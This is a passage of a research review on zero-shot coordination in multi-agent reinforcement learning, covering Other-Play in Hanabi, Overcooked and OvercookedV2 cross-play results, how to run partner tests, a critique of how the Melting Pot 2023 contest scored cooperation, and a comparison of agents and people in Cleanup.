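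The method assumes that somebody has specified which options are equivalent and that the unfamiliar partner's designers used the same method. Even when both assumptions hold, several incompatible solutions can remain. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) demonstrates this with a two-stage lever game and adds a tie-breaking rule.

In some games, no strategy lets unfamiliar partners coordinate reliably. If matching on any of the ten levers gave a reward of 1, players without a prior agreement could average at most 0.1. A low cross-play score in such a game results from the game's structure rather than a fault in the agents.

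### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play in the card game Hanabi, where players depend on hints about their own cards and the maximum score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffled them. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs, and paired agents trained with the same method.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
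|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With a task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict the differences in cross-play. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffles the colours during training to remove conventions that depend on a particular colour. However, one of its agents learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling can't remove that convention because it is the same for all colours.

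The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club. They averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent from earlier work. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 deals and tied on two. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. An agent's cross-play score with others trained by the same algorithm can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do with people.

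### Overcooked with human partners

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the Overcooked environment to compare agents trained with other agents to agents trained with a model of human play. For each of five kitchens, they recorded people playing together, divided the recordings into two sets, and trained a network to imitate the players in each set. They then trained a new agent with one network as its partner and tested it with the other, which stood in for a human and which the agent had not played with before.

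Self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the human stand-in they struggled to match a network that imitated people. Agents trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in. Some of the self-play agents' drop in score was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker cook than a trained agent. To measure how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the stand-in. The self-play agents scored well below that agent, so the stand-in's weakness doesn't explain the whole drop.

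Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agents trained with the human model scored higher than both the self-play agents and the agents trained in a population. In the other two, they roughly matched the better of those two types. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people learned to work around an agent's habits. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, self-play agents tended to stick to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

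These results may arise because the agents learned conventions that clash with human ones, or because they fail in situations that their usual partner never creates. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, partly because planning agents, which can handle any state, showed the same broad pattern. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

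### Conventions or unfamiliar states

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separates the two explanations with a guessing game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each press lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The players need no convention, yet ten pairs trained in self-play failed when they swapped partners, because each Bob had learned about only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

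The researchers then looked for the same problem in Overcooked. They trained ten ordinary self-play agents for each kitchen, and ten more as follows:

1. Let every pair of agents play, and save every tenth state in a shared collection.
2. Train each agent in self-play as usual, but start each episode from a random state in the collection.
3. Repeat both steps, for ten rounds in all.

Different agents never trained together, so they could not agree on conventions by practicing with each other. Both groups trained for the same total number of steps.

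| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

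In Counter Circuit, state augmentation cuts the gap from 104 (163 − 59) to 44 (184 − 140), a reduction of 58%. The reduction is 87% in Forced Coordination and 40% in Coordination Ring. The first two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with, so they are little use for detecting private conventions.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar states and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, 60% of the gap remains. Clashing conventions probably explain some of it, because cooks can go round the ring in either direction. But cross-play scores there more than doubled, and the gap understates this improvement because self-play scores rose too.

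The experiment also gave the agents help that real strangers wouldn't have, because all ten practised from the collection, which included states that their future test partners had produced. Testing them with new agents that had not contributed to the collection would show how much of the improvement depends on this help.

### What OvercookedV2 adds

In the original game both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything, a weakness that the audit of its information demands also examined. OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see and can randomise starting positions. It also adds several recipes and an indicator that shows the current one only to cooks nearby. The new kitchens pose three kinds of problem:

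- In Grounded Coordination, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner, but pressing it costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button. The cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and have to work out a signal as they play.
- In Demo Cook, one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the other uses.

The table gives average self-play and cross-play scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind. Fictitious co-play, the last method in the table, trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for wrong deliveries.

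| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol Formation | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154, −55 | 145, −81 | 172, 36 |
| State augmentation | 156, −17 | 161, −55 | 170, 112 |
| Other-Play | 122, 4 | 121, −3 | 149, 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64, 46 | 35, 6 | 22, 1 |

No method does well with unfamiliar partners in all three kitchens. State augmentation leaves cross-play scores below zero in the first two, so familiarity with more states isn't enough there. In Demo Cook it raises the cross-play score from 36 to 112, so unfamiliar states cause much of the difficulty in that kitchen.

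Researchers have made only limited use of the new kitchens so far. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests its method in the simpler Demo Cook kitchen and leaves the other layouts to future work. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) instead restricts what agents can see in three other environments, including a version of Overcooked and a Melting Pot game, and reports the highest average score in each.

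### Training across many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agents trained only with copies of themselves and never saw the five original kitchens, but had a higher average cross-play score in those kitchens than agents trained there, including agents trained with fictitious co-play. In 100 other new kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero.

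Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with agents in one of two original kitchens. The agents trained on many kitchens scored higher than the fictitious co-play agents but lower than agents trained with E3T, a method that makes the training partner act partly at random. People nevertheless collided less often with the many-kitchen agents and rated them as more adaptable and less frustrating than the E3T agents. Adapting to their partners may have lowered the many-kitchen agents' scores when people played badly.

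A later comparison by Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, was less favourable to the many-kitchen agents. They had lower cross-play scores than fictitious co-play in three of the four kitchens tabulated, including 52 against 107 in Counter Circuit. Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps, while Kang and colleagues used 3 billion for the many-kitchen agents and 30 million for fictitious co-play. The smaller budget is unlikely to explain why fictitious co-play did better, so other implementation details probably matter.

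Even agents trained by ordinary self-play get different cross-play scores in different papers. In Forced Coordination, Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 199 in self-play and 138 in cross-play, while Kang and colleagues' agents scored 200 and 10. Both groups trained ten agents with versions of PPO. A new method therefore needs to be compared with baselines run in the same code, not with cross-play scores copied from another paper.

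Kang and colleagues' method, State-Blocked Coordination, creates varied partners by penalising them for approaching chosen states. In a cooking game, for example, a cook penalised for using one route learns another. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself. It had the highest cross-play score in all four kitchens and also scored best with 40 human participants. In another game, four agents must reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with familiar partners and 77 with unfamiliar ones, while those trained with State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 and 957.

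In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained a population of self-play agents on generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population. The new agent also had to predict the next state, which required it to anticipate its partner. In a simpler foraging game, varied environments alone did not prevent private conventions. With new partners and new goal positions, agents trained only on varied environments scored about half as much as the new agent.

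The combined method also scored significantly higher than every alternative in tests with 73 people in two original kitchens, although it had not trained in them. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners' action probabilities differed in the same situations. On average, the method's population was the least varied of the four they compared, so its success doesn't come simply from having the most varied partners. The prediction task accounts for part of the improvement, because removing it clearly lowered cross-play scores.

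### Running a partner test

**Researchers should train at least ten agents independently with each method.** If training is equally likely to produce either of two conventions, the chance that every run produces the same one is 25% with three runs, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. When that happens, pairing the agents with each other can't reveal whether they would fail with partners who use the other convention. Ten runs can still miss a rare convention. If each run has a 90% chance of producing one convention, there is about a 35% chance that all ten will produce it.

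Cross-play testing pairs every agent with every other one, in both seats, and records the results in a matrix. In an invented example with four agents, A and B walk clockwise round a kitchen and C and D walk anticlockwise. For simplicity, the example assumes that swapping seats makes no difference.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 190 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 190 | 210 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 190 | 180 |
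| D | 30 | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal, average 200. The six pairs of different agents average (190 + 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 + 180)/6 = 75, so the gap is 125. No pair scores near 75. The average doesn't show that pairs with the same convention do almost as well as in self-play, while the others nearly fail.

Ten agents form 45 pairs, but the pairs' scores are not independent, because one poor agent affects nine of them. When Hu and colleagues left out the worst of their 12 agents trained with the standard algorithm plus Other-Play, the average cross-play score rose from 15.32 to 18.28. Researchers should therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling agents rather than pairs.

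Studies should report the cross-play score as well as the gap, because an agent that does badly with everyone also has a small gap. In Kang and colleagues' Counter Circuit results, fictitious co-play had a gap of only 4, compared with 78 for State-Blocked Coordination, but State-Blocked Coordination scored higher with strangers (168 versus 107).

**Tests should also include held-out partners that differ in skill and style.** These are partners that researchers don't use for training or tuning, much like the fixed background populations in Melting Pot. Agents saved early, midway and late in training provide a range of skill. Agents trained with other methods help reveal a convention that every run of one method shares, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues paired agents across methods for this reason.

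Partners need to differ in more than skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to cook only tomato soup. An agent trained with fictitious co-play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. A good set of partners would include cooks who prefer certain ingredients, take unusual routes or leave plates in odd places.

Researchers should also train a separate agent with each held-out partner to see what score is possible with that partner, as Carroll and colleagues did with their human stand-in. Without this comparison, a low score could be due only to the partner playing badly. The kitchen should also make high scores impossible without a partner's help. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses kitchens like this and tests teams of three as well as two.

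**Claims about people require tests with people.** Agents that stand in for people are useful for early tests but don't adapt as people do. People also vary. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent played Coordination Ring with 25 people, and only 47% of the situations it met clearly matched one of the conventions the researchers had identified.

Participants should not know which method trained their partner, and the order in which they play with the different methods' agents should vary from one participant to the next. Each method needs several separately trained agents, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. Researchers should record ratings and collisions as well as returns, since the scores and ratings in Jha and colleagues' study favoured different agents.

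### Teams that do train together

A reasonable objection to testing agents with unfamiliar partners is that many real teams practise together. A surgical team or a string quartet relies on habits that a newcomer wouldn't know, but this doesn't show that its members can't cooperate. A company that trains all its warehouse robots together may never need them to work with another company's robots. Hu and colleagues treat coordination with training partners and coordination with unfamiliar agents as separate problems.

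The objection is correct when the claim is about a fixed team. High self-play scores can then be good evidence of teamwork if the task requires it, even when the cross-play gap is large. The gap matters if researchers claim that their agents have a general ability to cooperate, or if the team will change. Even the warehouse company may have to replace one robot's policy without changing the others.

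Even a fixed team can encounter unfamiliar states, such as when a member drops an onion in an unusual place or arrives late. Agents that fail with strangers because they can't handle such states may also fail with each other. Researchers can check this by starting familiar partners from unusual states. The test with strangers is also stricter than many real situations because it gives the agents no time to practise. If newcomers would normally have an hour to learn a team's habits, researchers can let the agents practise for a comparable period before measuring their score.

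## Interpreting cooperation scores: the Melting Pot contest

Cross-play tests produce a matrix of scores for each training method, which is too much detail for ranking many entries. Melting Pot, the collection of games described earlier, reduces a group's results with unfamiliar agents to one number. A public contest in 2023 used that number to rank entries by their cooperative intelligence. A set of hand-written rules placed first.

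### How Melting Pot scores a group

Researchers can run a game as often as they like to train a group of agents, called the focal population. They then test these agents in scenarios, which combine the same game with a background population of fixed agents that the focal agents have never met. Each scenario sets how many players come from each population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which presents the version used in the contest, distinguishes two modes. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, and the scenario tests whether the focal agents keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether focal agents can adopt their conventions without further training.

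The score is the focal per-capita return, (R₁ + … + Rₘ)/m, where m is the number of focal players and Rᵢ is the return of focal player i. Leibo and colleagues left background players out of this average when they introduced the protocol. Designers don't know in advance how many of their agents will play in a scenario. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest* that this matters because one agent that takes too much from a shared resource may do little harm, while a group of such agents can ruin it.

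Returns in different games are not comparable, so the contest put them on a common scale. The rules published by AIcrowd, the platform that hosted it, amount to this formula for each scenario:

normalised score = (focal return − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline).

The baselines included agents that act at random, several standard learning algorithms, and "exploiters" trained on the test scenarios. Scores are scaled so that the worst baseline gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the worst earns 20 and the best earns 120, a return of 95 gives a score of 0.75 and a return of 145 gives 1.25. Scores are averaged within each game and then across games.

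The effect of extra return on the score therefore depends on how far apart the baselines are. An extra return of 5 adds 0.05 to the score in this example, but it would add 1 if the baselines earned 100 and 105. Scores also have no upper limit, so a very good result in one game can make up for failure in another. An entry that scored 2.4, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2 in four games would average 1.15 and beat an entry that scored 1.1 in all of them.

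### The four games and the final test

| Game | Players | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect "cooperate" or "defect" resources, then meet another player for a payoff |
| Clean Up | 7 | Eat apples, which grow only if somebody cleans the river |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eat berries and replant them in other colours; the commonest colour ripens fastest, but players prefer different colours |
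| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls for reward, break into other rooms, and shoot rivals out of the game for good |

The organisers trained the background agents to carry out specified behaviours and combined these behaviours with short scripts. In Clean Up, some background agents never clean and others clean only if another player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, some always cooperate, while others cooperate until players have defected on them one, two or three times and then always defect.

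During development, 73 teams submitted entries and could study 22 public scenarios. The organisers kept another 51 scenarios for the final test. For ten days before the test, 23 teams received scores on 12 of these scenarios and could adjust their agents in response. Each of these teams then chose up to three entries, and the organisers ran them on all 51 scenarios, normally for 80 episodes each.

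The teams never saw the code for the held-out scenarios, but they had received feedback on nearly a quarter of them. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had expected. The contest was therefore a weaker test of how agents perform in unfamiliar situations than it would have been if all 51 scenarios had been entirely new to the teams.

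Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, the level of the best baseline. The ranking stayed the same when the organisers discarded the top and bottom quarters of the episodes, although the scores moved closer together. A few lucky episodes are therefore unlikely to explain who won.

### What the winning policy did

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game. Trivedi and colleagues describe them in detail:

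- **Allelopathic Harvest.** Agents go to the nearest ripe berry. If they see none, they turn other berries red. They shoot any green player that comes within range. The team also submitted a version in which agents prefer green berries.
- **Clean Up.** Agents line up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others eat apples. A cleaner goes to eat if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or enough other players in the water, and returns to cleaning when it finds no apples.
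- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Agents prefer red resources and take green ones if they see no red. They then approach the nearest available player.
- **Territory.** Agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. Any neighbour that doesn't perform the same sequence must be an outsider. Agents avoid an outsider's line of fire and attack outsiders they can reach, taking advantage of the delay before an outsider can shoot again.

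Another team links red resources with defection, so the winning policy evidently preferred to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma game. The Clean Up rules are more cooperative, since they make some agents do unrewarded work, but the winning team worked out this division of labour in advance rather than having the agents discover it.

The opening sequence in Territory is a private convention of the kind that cross-play tests expose, but it raises the score in Melting Pot because several players in a scenario may come from the same entry and only their returns count. In an invented example, three players would each earn 10 if they left one another alone. Two focal agents recognise each other, remove the third player and earn 14 each. The focal per-capita return rises from 10 to 14, while the total return falls from 30 to 28.

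The organisers found this pattern in recordings of the contest. In one Territory episode, two focal agents removed the only background agent and then shared the territory. Among the leading teams, entries with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, a problem that was particularly severe for hand-written policies. The top two teams also ranked highly because of their results in a few games and did badly in the others.

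Before the contest, the Cooperative AI Foundation said that agents would need to cooperate to earn a high per-capita return. Trivedi and colleagues' abstract still describes Melting Pot as measuring cooperative intelligence, but the body of their paper gives good reasons to doubt this. They write that they had not expected learned policies to exploit the distinction between focal and background agents, and had not allowed for hand-written policies.

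### Estimating abilities from the scores

An average score can't show whether an entry did well by cooperating. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by analysing 26 entries from 12 teams. They used Measurement Layouts, a type of statistical model that infers a system's abilities from its results on tasks with known demands.

The contest organisers had already labelled each of the 51 scenarios yes or no for 16 demands, such as "reciprocity" and "forgiveness". Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels: prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity. They removed labels that duplicated others. They also removed labels that were not correlated with lower scores, because a demand should make a scenario harder.

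They averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 16 results per scenario for most entries and four for the eight low-scoring entries that had played only 20 episodes. They then rescaled the results to lie between 0 and 1 and fitted a separate model to each entry. For result i and demand j, the model is:

λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ

Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇

- δᵢⱼ is 1 if the scenario has demand j and 0 if it doesn't.
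- θⱼ is the entry's ability to meet demand j, from 0 to 1. Before seeing the data, the model treats all values as equally likely.
- ρ is the base chance, which stands in for the ability wherever a demand is absent. The model starts with the assumption that it is probably high, with an average of 0.83.
- Λᵢ is the predicted score. Observed scores vary around it according to a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. A further parameter, ν, determines how closely they cluster.

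The model multiplies the seven terms, so a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. For example, two hypothetical entries might face some scenarios with none of the seven demands and others that all have the same two.

| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Abilities for the two demands | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| Score with both demands | 0.9⁵ × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.177 | 0.8⁵ × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.184 |
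| Score with no demands | 0.9⁷ = 0.478 | 0.8⁷ = 0.210 |
| Average over an even mix | 0.328 | 0.197 |

B is better at both abilities that the demanding scenarios require, but A easily wins on an even mix of scenarios. B would win only if about 98% of the scenarios required both abilities. The choice of scenarios can therefore determine whether a contest rewards the abilities it was designed to test.

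### Comparison with black-box predictors

Tešić and colleagues compared their model with three "assessors", which predict scores from the same labels without estimating abilities. These were linear regression, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and tabPFN (a neural network for tables of data). They also compared it with a baseline that always predicts an entry's average score.

For most entries, all four models beat the simple baseline. XGBoost and tabPFN were slightly more accurate than linear regression and the Measurement Layout. For several entries, none of the models predicted well, so the labels must have missed much of what determined the scores. The reason to use the Measurement Layout is that it gives an interpretable profile and is only slightly less accurate.

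The loss was larger in an earlier analysis of eight entries, included in Trivedi and colleagues' contest report. The analysis used the four games and four labels as inputs. Always predicting an entry's mean score gave an average squared error of 0.042, compared with 0.025 for a Measurement Layout and 0.012 for XGBoost. But XGBoost had an advantage because it learned from all eight entries together, while each Measurement Layout learned from only one.

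The newer comparison is also an easier test than it may appear. For most entries, Tešić and colleagues used 653 of the 816 results for fitting and the other 163 for testing. Each scenario supplied 16 results, and 163 isn't a multiple of 16, so the test set can't consist entirely of complete scenarios. If they split the results at random, as seems likely, nearly every test result came from a scenario also used for fitting. In that case, the comparison measures how well the models predict more episodes of the same scenarios, not new scenarios.

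### The estimated profiles

Some entries with lower scores had higher estimated prosocial abilities than the leaders. The table compares the winning team's best entry with an entry from team 5. Under the model, each value has a 94% probability of falling within its range.

| | Winning team, entry 3 | Team 5, entry 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) |
| Convention following | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.68 (0.63–0.73) |
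| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 (0.30–0.55) | 0.55 (0.43–0.67) |
| Time pressure | 0.39 (0.31–0.48) | 0.54 (0.45–0.63) |
| Teaching | 0.77 (0.61–0.93) | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 0.68 (0.58–0.78) |
| Visitor | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) | 0.64 (0.58–0.69) |
| Base chance | 0.84 (0.83–0.84) | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) |

Team 5's entry is clearly ahead on reciprocity and convention following, and the winner on the visitor label and the base chance. The ranges for the other four abilities overlap. Tešić and colleagues report a similar pattern across the entries that their model fitted well enough. These entries differed little on teaching, forgiveness and time pressure, and the higher-scoring ones had higher base chances.

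An analysis of the Melting Pot contest concludes that some high scorers succeeded through general competence and did better in scenarios that required no cooperative abilities. It also finds it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial behaviour.

### How far the model supports this

The model multiplies the base chance, ρ, once for each absent demand, so an entry's predicted score when no demands are present is ρ⁷, not ρ itself. For the two entries in the table, with base chances of 0.84 and 0.80, that gives 0.29 and 0.22. The winner's predicted score is therefore about a third higher, even though the base chances are close. Tešić and colleagues chose the model's starting assumption because they expected success to be likely when no demand is present, but with the repeated multiplication it implies an average score of only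 5/12, or 0.42, in that case.

An entry's base chance is also almost automatically correlated with its total score. Even when a scenario has only one demand, the base chance enters the prediction six times. Because the labels are sparse, a generally high-scoring entry will get a high base chance even if it does equally well in demanding scenarios. Comparing the entries' actual scores in scenarios with and without each demand would better show whether the leaders owed their advantage to undemanding scenarios.

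The estimated abilities mainly show how much an entry's score changes when a demand is present, not how well it performs then. If convention following is the only demand, the predicted score is ρ⁶θ, which is 0.196 for the winner and 0.182 for team 5's entry, even though the winner's estimated ability is lower. For reciprocity, the gap in ability is large enough to reverse the order, and the predicted scores are 0.189 for team 5's entry and 0.143 for the winner.

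For some entries, certain labels don't act as demands. The winner's visitor ability is higher than its base chance, so the model predicts a 16% higher score when the visitor label is present. One low-scoring entry from team 11 has four abilities above its base chance. A label can correlate negatively with scores across all the leading entries and still mark easier scenarios for one of them.

The selection of labels makes "no demand" harder to interpret. "Time pressure" occurs in exactly the same scenarios as "partner choice" and "ostracism", and "teaching" occurs in the same ones as "sanctioning". The data can't show whether an entry with a high teaching score is good at teaching or at punishing. Another six labels, including "defense" and "flexibility", were dropped because they didn't correlate negatively with scores. A scenario with no demands in the model may therefore require one of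 those abilities. A label could have been dropped because the strongest entries had learned to meet that demand well.

An apparent ability may also be partly an effect of the game. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for differences between the four games. The earlier analysis found that the winner's best entry was among the worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma game, where agents obviously need reciprocity. The entry's low reciprocity estimate may largely reflect that result.

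Tešić and colleagues discuss profiles only for entries where the model's R² was above 0.25, meaning that it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. Excluding profiles that predict badly is reasonable, but the pattern then describes only the entries whose scores the labels predicted well enough to pass this threshold. Even for these, the model may leave most of the variation unexplained. Several entries also came from the same team, so there are fewer independent examples than profiles.

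### The winner and the other teams

The evidence about the winning entry doesn't depend on this model. The entry's rules are public, and they include a way to identify outsiders and a plan for attacking them. The organisers' recordings and the background agents' returns show that an entry could behave this way and score highly. An entry could therefore win without the general ability to cooperate that the contest was meant to measure.

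Tešić and colleagues infer from high base chances that several of the other leading teams' learned policies "might have narrowly specialised" in situations where cooperation brought no advantage. This is a conjecture, because general competence would produce the same base chances. An agent that finds apples quickly and avoids obstacles will do well in most scenarios, whether or not its designers aimed at the undemanding ones.

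The teams' own accounts are better evidence of what they intended. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-motivation Collaboration*, by the second-placed team, describes learned agents guided by a pre-set strategy and says they achieved "nuanced cooperation". According to the contest report, this team also wanted its agents to recognise one another. In Territory, the agents first painted the walls in a set pattern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, the team wanted them to cooperate with one another and cooperate less, or defect, with outsiders.

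One team that used only learning thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma game was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against the rest. It instead trained its agents to cooperate with everybody, partly because they could not easily tell the two groups apart. Another team's hand-written agents tried to cooperate first and switched to defection after others repeatedly defected, which is much closer to reciprocity. So the winner was not the only team that wanted to favour its own group, but not all the leading teams acted on that wish. This does not show that the leading teams targeted scenarios where cooperation was unnecessary.

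### Better scenarios and fuller results

Contest organisers could build each demand into a pair of scenarios instead of adding labels afterwards. In Clean Up, for example, focal agents could visit background agents that always clean. In a second, otherwise identical scenario, the background agents would clean only if the visitors do. An agent that never cleans should do well in the first scenario and badly in the second. If it does well in both, the second scenario doesn't demand a contribution, even if it is labelled as doing so. Testing simple policies like this before the contest would be safer than selecting labels by their correlation with the contestants' scores.

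Tešić and colleagues recommend labels that are less sparse and don't duplicate one another. Both changes would help, especially if every demand appeared in several games, because researchers could then distinguish an ability from skill at one game. To test whether the estimated abilities predict performance in new scenarios, researchers should leave some whole scenarios out when fitting the model and then predict the scores in them.

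The final scenarios should be more varied than those used for feedback and entirely separate from them. Organisers could also mix agents from different teams, as in cross-play. An opening sequence that only one team knows would then help less, and attacking every agent that does not perform it would harm other contestants whose returns count.

Trivedi and colleagues recommend ranking entries by their results in each game and using several measures of welfare. Reports should therefore give separate results for each game and for resident and visitor modes. They should also compare the background agents' return with what those agents earn when a known cooperative policy replaces the focal agents.

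A low background return can result from cooperation. Punishing a free-rider lowers the free-rider's return but may help everyone else, and the Cooperative AI Foundation counts sanctions against defectors as cooperative behaviour. Background returns should therefore be listed by type of agent. For example, some of the public Territory scenarios include background agents that do nothing, so a focal group that removes them can't be defending itself or punishing anyone.

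## Comparing agents with people and with deployed AI systems

The Melting Pot contest compared artificial agents only with one another. Researchers also use such agents to explain how people cooperate or to predict how deployed AI systems will behave. These explanations and predictions need evidence from outside the simulation, and the kind of evidence depends on what the simulation is for.

### Three uses of a simulation

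The most modest use of these environments is to show that a mechanism can produce cooperation, as Hughes and colleagues did with inequity aversion. This requires a game in which agents can gain by defecting, a comparison with agents that lack the mechanism, and several training runs. It doesn't require data on people, but it also doesn't show whether people use the mechanism.

A simulation can also reproduce a qualitative pattern, such as people contributing more when others can see them. Checking this requires data from people in a comparable game. The pattern should not follow directly from what the researchers built into the agents, and it helps if a rival model predicts a different pattern. A model that only has to predict the direction of one change will be right half the time by chance.

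Predicting magnitudes, such as how many more apples a group will collect, is much more demanding. People and agents need to play by the same rules. Researchers then fit the model to people's behaviour in one condition and, without changing it, check its predictions against what people do in another.

### People and agents in Cleanup

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars showed how much each player had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar.

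The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition, divided them into groups of five and recorded seven episodes per group. Besides the reward for apples, each agent received a reputation term:

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The form is that of inequity aversion, but the term compares work instead of earnings. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so cleaning less than average cost far more than cleaning more. In the anonymous condition, agents received information only about the cleaning of others within nine squares.

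| Average per episode | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group return | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Steps spent cleaning, whole group | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Territoriality in the river | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Territoriality is 1 if players clean entirely separate parts of the river and 0 if they all use the same parts. Turn-taking is 1 if all five players rotate through the river in order and 0 if one player makes every visit.

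All four measures moved in the same direction for people and agents, and every change was statistically significant, but the changes differed in size. Identifiability raised the agents' return by 78% and people's by 25%. A model scaled to match people's return of 982 in the anonymous condition would have predicted about 1,750 in the identifiable condition. People's actual return was 1,227, so the predicted gain would have been about three times the actual gain.

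### How much the matching patterns support

The rise in cleaning is weak evidence for the model because the reputation term nearly guarantees it. An agent loses reward when it can observe that it is cleaning less than the others, as it can in the identifiable condition. McKee and colleagues treat this result as a check that the model works. Their crucial test is where and when players clean, which the reward does not specify.

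The turn-taking result is less convincing than its significance suggests. The score for each visit to the river depends on how many visits others have made since that player's last one. If five players entered at random, each equally likely to be next, the score would average about 0.59. People scored 0.58 when anonymous and 0.62 when identifiable, so they may hardly have rotated. The small rise could come from players sharing visits more equally, without anybody waiting for a turn. The agents' score of 0.75 is clearly above the random level.

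The reputation term may also encourage rotation more directly than it appears to. An agent's record of recent cleaning halves about every 23 steps after it stops, so an agent that stays in the orchard soon falls behind any agent still cleaning the river. Other motives can lead to different arrangements, as when Hughes and colleagues' groups settled on two regular cleaners under inequity aversion. Running several such models in the same game and comparing each with people would test the reputation explanation much more strongly.

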